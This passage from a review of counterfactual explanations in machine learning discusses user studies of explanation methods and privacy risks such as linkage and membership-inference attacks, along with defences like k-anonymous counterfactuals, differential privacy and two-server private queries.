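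This is the most direct evidence against returning stored cases unchanged, but the game was a hard test for them. The full dataset contained every possible combination of plants, and the training data were a sample of it, so a combination missing from the training data was no less realistic than one that was present. The native counterfactuals were further from the player's choice without being more realistic. In lending, some combinations are unrealistic, and applicants know enough to recognise many of them. The experiment shows the disadvantage of a more distant example, which probably exists for loans too, but it can't show whether greater realism would outweigh it.

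The closest counterfactuals seem to help people learn. In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players of the same game did better with them than with no explanation, and also gave better subjective judgements.

### Turning numbers into categories

Warren and colleagues designed their case-based method around an experiment on learning. Participants guessed 40 predictions of whether a drinker was over the limit, and after each guess they saw the answer, with or without an explanation. They then predicted 40 new cases without help. Those who had received counterfactuals were more accurate than those who had received no explanation. Between the two phases, though, accuracy improved only for the categorical features (sex and whether the stomach was full), not for weight, units drunk or duration.

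Warren and colleagues concluded that explanations should use categories where possible. Counterfactuals that do so are rare in recorded data. In the German credit data, for example, no native counterfactual with one or two differences involved a category. Their method therefore finds about 20 candidates by adapting stored pairs, then replaces the numbers in one of two ways:

- The global version calls a value "high" if it is above the dataset's median and "low" otherwise. If the old and new values get the same label, that difference disappears.
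- The local version says only whether the new value is "higher" or "lower" than the query's. Among equally sparse candidates, it prefers the one whose changes go in the most common direction.

The toy loan shows why the global version has trouble. NICE's counterfactual raises the applicant's income from 30 to 40 and her years employed from 2 to 4. The median income in the case base is 40 and the median number of years is 1, so the global version labels both incomes "low" and both periods "high", and neither change appears in the explanation. From the local version, she correctly learns that she needed a higher income and more years in her job, but not how much higher or how many more.

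On seven datasets, the global version covered only about 39% of queries when every difference had to survive, and 80% when only one had to. The local version avoids the problem, and its counterfactuals were only slightly further from the query than those of a version that chose the closest candidate (a relative distance of 0.99 against 0.93).

Warren and colleagues did not test the converted explanations on people. Sex and a full stomach are already categories, so the experiment doesn't show that calling a weight "high" makes it equally easy to learn. Warren and colleagues also describe the effect of feature type as independent of the effect of explanation, so people may learn categorical features more easily with or without counterfactuals. Removing the number seems a mistake for someone who wants to act on the advice, and the paper suggests adding the original values when users need them.

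### One counterfactual for several people

Dairy farmers who tried out a model for predicting disease in cows gave researchers another idea. They often saw warnings about several similar animals at once, and wanted a common explanation. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Take the query and its four nearest neighbours with the same predicted outcome.
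2. Generate an ordinary counterfactual for each of the five, and find the features that change most often.
3. Take values for these features from stored cases with the other outcome.
4. Copy each set of values into all five instances, and keep the set that changes the most predictions.

For a model that predicts income, separate counterfactuals might change Tom's working week to 50 hours, Mary's to 62 and Joe's to 45. The group counterfactual changes all three to 50 hours.

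The team tested this on 207 people, who again saw 40 explained predictions and then made 40 of their own. One group got separate counterfactuals, a second got group counterfactuals, and a third got group counterfactuals and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. Their own predictions were right 81.6%, 83.9% and 83.2% of the time, respectively. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, confidence, satisfaction or trust.

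Warren and colleagues nevertheless report "modest but definite improvements", based on a test for a trend across the three conditions. That test appears to treat the 40 questions, not the participants, as its units, so it is weak evidence that other people would benefit. Accuracy in all conditions rose from 79.5% to 82.9% between the phases, but every group received explanations, so practice with feedback could account for the rise. High accuracy from the start also left little room for improvement. Group counterfactuals remain a reasonable idea for farmers who have to treat a whole herd, but there isn't much evidence yet that they improve understanding.

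### Liking an explanation without doing better

In the alien game, performance differed but opinions did not. *ACTER* (2024) found the reverse. It explains failures of systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) by showing which earlier actions would have avoided them. Users found these counterfactuals significantly more useful, detailed and actionable than explanations that suggested no actions, but they were no better at identifying or correcting the failures.

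Other tests of performance have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite a study with a simulated app for predicting blood sugar, in which neither contrastive rules nor examples improved people's performance compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals helped in the blood-alcohol experiments, though Gates and colleagues describe their advantage over causal explanations as slight.

None of these experiments measured whether refused applicants make changes that get them approved, which is the outcome that matters to a lender. A study could randomly assign refused applicants to see either the nearest approved case or the smallest sufficient change, then compare how many in each group later qualify.

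## Privacy when the explanation is a real record

A lender that shows a refused applicant the nearest approved case reveals another customer's financial details. Leaving out the name gives that customer little protection if the applicant can work out who they are.

### Recognising the person on file

In *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) call this an explanation linkage attack. It relies on quasi-identifiers, which are features such as age, sex and town that rarely identify anyone separately but often do together. In *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, Goethals (2024) cites a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. This table shows some of the invented records she uses to illustrate the attack.

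| | Age | Sex | City | Income | Status | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa (the query) | 21 | F | Brussels | $50,000 | single | refused |
| Fiona | 24 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | single | approved |
| Gina | 27 | F | Antwerp | $80,000 | married | approved |
| Ingrid | 26 | F | Antwerp | $60,000 | single | refused |

Lisa's nearest unlike neighbour is Fiona, so the lender tells Lisa that she would have got the loan if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the files, so if Lisa knows who the customers are, she now knows Fiona's income. Lisa, who is single, also knows that Fiona is single, because a native counterfactual has the same value as the applicant for every feature the explanation leaves out.

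An attacker can also submit made-up applications to collect records. Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, did this with a version of DiCE that returns only training cases. They recovered real records in every test on census and heart-disease data. The records they missed were too far from the other class to be anyone's counterfactual.

Goethals considers the risk highest when explanations go to people outside the organisation. She expects this to happen with systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, because Article 13(1) requires them to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output. In the 2021 draft she quotes, "users" are organisations such as banks, not credit applicants. Article 13(1) doesn't specifically require counterfactuals and has no rule on whose data an explanation may contain.

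### Explanations that fit at least k people

A dataset is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. The usual way to achieve this is to make the whole dataset less precise, for example by replacing ages with age ranges. Goethals and her co-authors change only the record that the applicant will see. They call a counterfactual k-anonymous if its quasi-identifiers fit at least k people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, works as follows:

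1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour. If its quasi-identifiers already fit k people, go to step 3.
2. Pick one of the 20 closest cases with the wanted outcome at random, and widen the quasi-identifiers to cover both cases. Repeat until they fit k people.
3. Add or remove single values as long as this improves the explanation and it still fits k people.
4. Do all this three times and keep the best result.

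For Lisa, the program widens Fiona's age to 24–27 to include Gina. Ingrid is also in this range, so the explanation now fits three people. It still gives Fiona's exact income and status, because the algorithm assumes outsiders don't know them.

Widening the range can make the advice wrong. In this example, the model approves a single woman from Antwerp with an income of $60,000 if she is 24 or 25, but refuses her if she is 26 or 27. Goethals measures this as

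pureness = value combinations with the wanted outcome / all value combinations that fit the explanation

which is 2/4 here. The explanation also becomes vaguer. For a numerical quasi-identifier, the vagueness is the width of the range divided by the feature's full range in the data. For a categorical one, it is the share of all categories that the explanation lists, or 0 if it lists only one. Lisa's explanation scores (3/47 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 2%.

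The table shows the average cost for k = 10. The comparison method, Mondrian, anonymises a whole dataset, and the lender then takes its counterfactuals from the anonymised data.

| Dataset | People with unique quasi-identifiers | Vagueness, CF-K / Mondrian | Pureness, CF-K / Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 3% | 1% / 16% | 100% / 90% |
| Contraception | 4% | 4% / 7% | 93% / 69% |
| German credit | 84% | 21% / 60% | 99% / 91% |
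| Heart disease | 5% | 3% / 53% | 100% / 100% |
| Hospital costs | 6% | 3% / 26% | 91% / 64% |
| Informs (income) | 76% | 10% / 36% | 85% / 72% |

CF-K was less vague on every dataset and at least as pure. Its explanations were vaguest where most people had unique quasi-identifiers. On five of the six datasets, they were also vaguer for the minority group, because fewer people share its members' characteristics. Each explanation took 4 to 32 seconds on a laptop.

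The protection is weaker than "one of k people" suggests. Anyone who knows that the lender refused Ingrid can rule her out, because the explanation must come from someone the model approves. A friend who also knows that Gina is married can then identify Fiona. The method in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), by Vo and colleagues, prevents the first inference by counting the model's prediction as a quasi-identifier. Goethals also warns that an attacker may combine several explanations, or find that everyone in the group has the same private value. A stricter standard, l-diversity, requires at least l different private values in each group.

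### How much hybrids give away

A hybrid takes only some of its values from the stored case. In the toy loan example, NICE copies case A's income of 40 and 4 years in the job but keeps the applicant's debt of 10, so she can no longer assume that A has the same debt.

A second application can reveal the rest of A's record, though. Suppose she applies again with an income of 40, a debt of 20 and 4 years in the job. The score is 4.0, so the lender refuses, and the nearest approved case is still A. The only value left to copy is A's debt of 6, which completes the record.

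A hybrid can also match a real record by chance. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, counted the training records that exactly matched each counterfactual. The table gives the averages.

| Dataset | Features | Stored cases returned by DiCE | NICE | Two optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS (income) | 10 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
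| Adult (income) | 9 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 8 | 3.45 | 3.02 | 0.00 |
| Heloc (home credit) | 23 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 0.81 should be at least 1, so the matching apparently missed some records. With 23 features, NICE's counterfactuals almost never matched anyone. The 0.76 for Adult may be more worrying than the figure for Compas, which looks the worst, because a counterfactual that matches several identical records doesn't single out any one person.

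Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, prefer synthetic counterfactuals to native ones partly because they think synthetic ones don't risk revealing training records. That is true of the two optimisers, but not of methods that copy values. They also describe a defence from Vo and colleagues, which gives intervals instead of exact numbers. This would hide A's exact debt but make the advice less precise.

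### Finding out who was in the training data

A different attacker already has someone's full record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if the training data come from a study of heart patients.

Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, show that even a synthetic counterfactual can help this attacker. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training cases, so people in the training data should be further from their counterfactuals than other people are. The attacker submits the record once and guesses that it was in the training data if

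d(x, x′) ≥ τ

for some threshold τ. A refined version trains substitute models without the person and compares the distances. The attacks work best when the model overfits and the data have many features.

With native counterfactuals, the distance also depends on where the stored cases lie, so it measures the distance to the boundary less directly. But the attacker learns a more certain fact, that the person in the explanation is one of the stored cases.

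Müssener and colleagues also use native counterfactuals to test whether the person described in a query is on file. They submit the person's record, then submit the counterfactual it returns, and check whether this second step returns the original record. In the toy loan, submitting case B returns A, and submitting A returns B, so B is on file. Submitting the query also returns A, but submitting A returns B instead of the query, so the query is not on file. The test was right more than 60% of the time in every experiment, compared with 50% for guessing. It misses people on file when another case is closer to the counterfactual. A lender can block the test by explaining only refusals, because the second step requires an explanation of an approval.

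For explanations that show similar cases, the test was always right, because the nearest neighbour of someone on file is her own record.

Babaei and colleagues assume an attacker who can't query the model and has only a collection of counterfactuals that other people received, plus some similar data. The attack combines several tests of whether a person's record is suspiciously close to that collection. On Compas, the smallest dataset, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.69, where 0.5 is random guessing. On the other three datasets, it was between 0.49 and 0.53.

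Babaei and colleagues conclude that instance-based methods are more vulnerable, but the highest AUC on Compas was for Wachter and colleagues' optimiser. They also found that the refined distance attack was mostly no better than guessing. That result needs checking because the written procedure in both papers treats large distances as a sign that the person was *not* in the training data, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind the attack.

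An attack that does little better than guessing on average can still pose a serious risk to a few people. When DiCE returned stored cases from Heloc, the attack identified 4.7% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. An attacker who knows that the lender returns unaltered records could look for exact matches, which would work better for the people whose records were returned.

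### Differential privacy

Pawelczyk and colleagues point to differential privacy as the standard way to prevent such attacks. A randomised program M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding one person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most 11%. Unlike the protection from k-anonymity, this limit holds however much the attacker already knows.

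No method that returns unaltered stored cases can satisfy this definition. Such a method can return case A when A is on file but never when A and any identical cases are absent, and no finite ε allows a possible output to become impossible. A lender could instead train the model with differential privacy and generate counterfactuals with an optimiser that uses only the model. The counterfactuals would then have the same privacy guarantee as the model. NICE would lose this guarantee because it uses the stored cases again, as would an optimiser that computes its MAD scaling from them.

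Differential privacy requires adding noise, which can make the model less accurate or the advice less reliable, and a smaller ε requires more noise. If the program consults the records for every explanation, the values of ε add up. By the simplest accounting, a thousand explanations at 0.1 each give a total of 100, which guarantees practically nothing. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) warns that enough queries could let an attacker reconstruct the training data through the distance attacks.

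### Stand-ins for medical images

Removing the name from a medical image may not protect the patient's privacy, because software can recognise patients from their chest X-rays. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (Montenegro et al., 2021) requires that an altered image used as an explanation make sense to a doctor, protect the patient's identity, and keep the evidence that made the case worth showing. A program designed only to make the patient unrecognisable might also remove signs of disease. Only one of the deep-learning methods the paper discusses tries to preserve features that matter for the task.

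Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, address this by separating the features that identify a patient from those that show the disease, so that a program can change only the identifying features. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also cites a 2024 method that uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator.

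Separating the features does not by itself give a mathematical guarantee like differential privacy's, and later recognition software may be able to identify an image that today's software cannot. The stand-in is also synthetic, so the program has to check that the model still gives it the right outcome.

### Hiding the query from the provider

The applicant may want privacy too, for example if she can apply only a few times and wants to improve her chances first. Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025), in *What If, But Privately*, let her find the nearest approved case without revealing her own data. Two servers that don't communicate each hold a copy of the approved cases. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

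1. The applicant's program picks a random vector Z. It sends x + Z to the first server and x + 2Z to the second. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so each message looks random by itself.
2. For each stored case y, the servers compute the squared distance from y to the message they received. The first adds a random number r that the servers share, and the second adds 2r. They return the results, A₁ and A₂.
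3. The program recovers the true squared distance: ‖y − x‖² = 2A₁ − A₂ + 2‖Z‖².
4. It picks the case with the smallest distance and fetches that record through another protocol, which hides its choice from the servers.

Suppose there is one feature, with x = 3, y = 4, Z = 20, r = 7 and the prime 101. The servers receive 23 and 43 and return 65 and 20. The program computes 130 − 20 + 800 = 910. Dividing this by 101 leaves a remainder of 1, which equals (4 − 3)².

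Neither server can learn anything about the applicant's data from its own message, however much computing power it has. If the servers combined their messages, they could work out the data immediately, since 2 × 23 − 43 = 3. The lender therefore can't run both servers, and has to trust another organisation with a copy of its customers' records. The method also needs a lot of communication. With 100,000 cases of 20 features each, every query sends about 200,000 numbers before the program fetches the record.

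In the simplest version, the applicant also learns her distance from every case on file. With three features, she could calculate everyone's exact values from four well-chosen queries. Meel and colleagues offer two versions that leak less, one of which reveals only differences between distances. Another extension lets the applicant secretly hold constant the features she can't change, but it needs three servers. In every version she receives a real customer's complete record, so she can still carry out the linkage attack.
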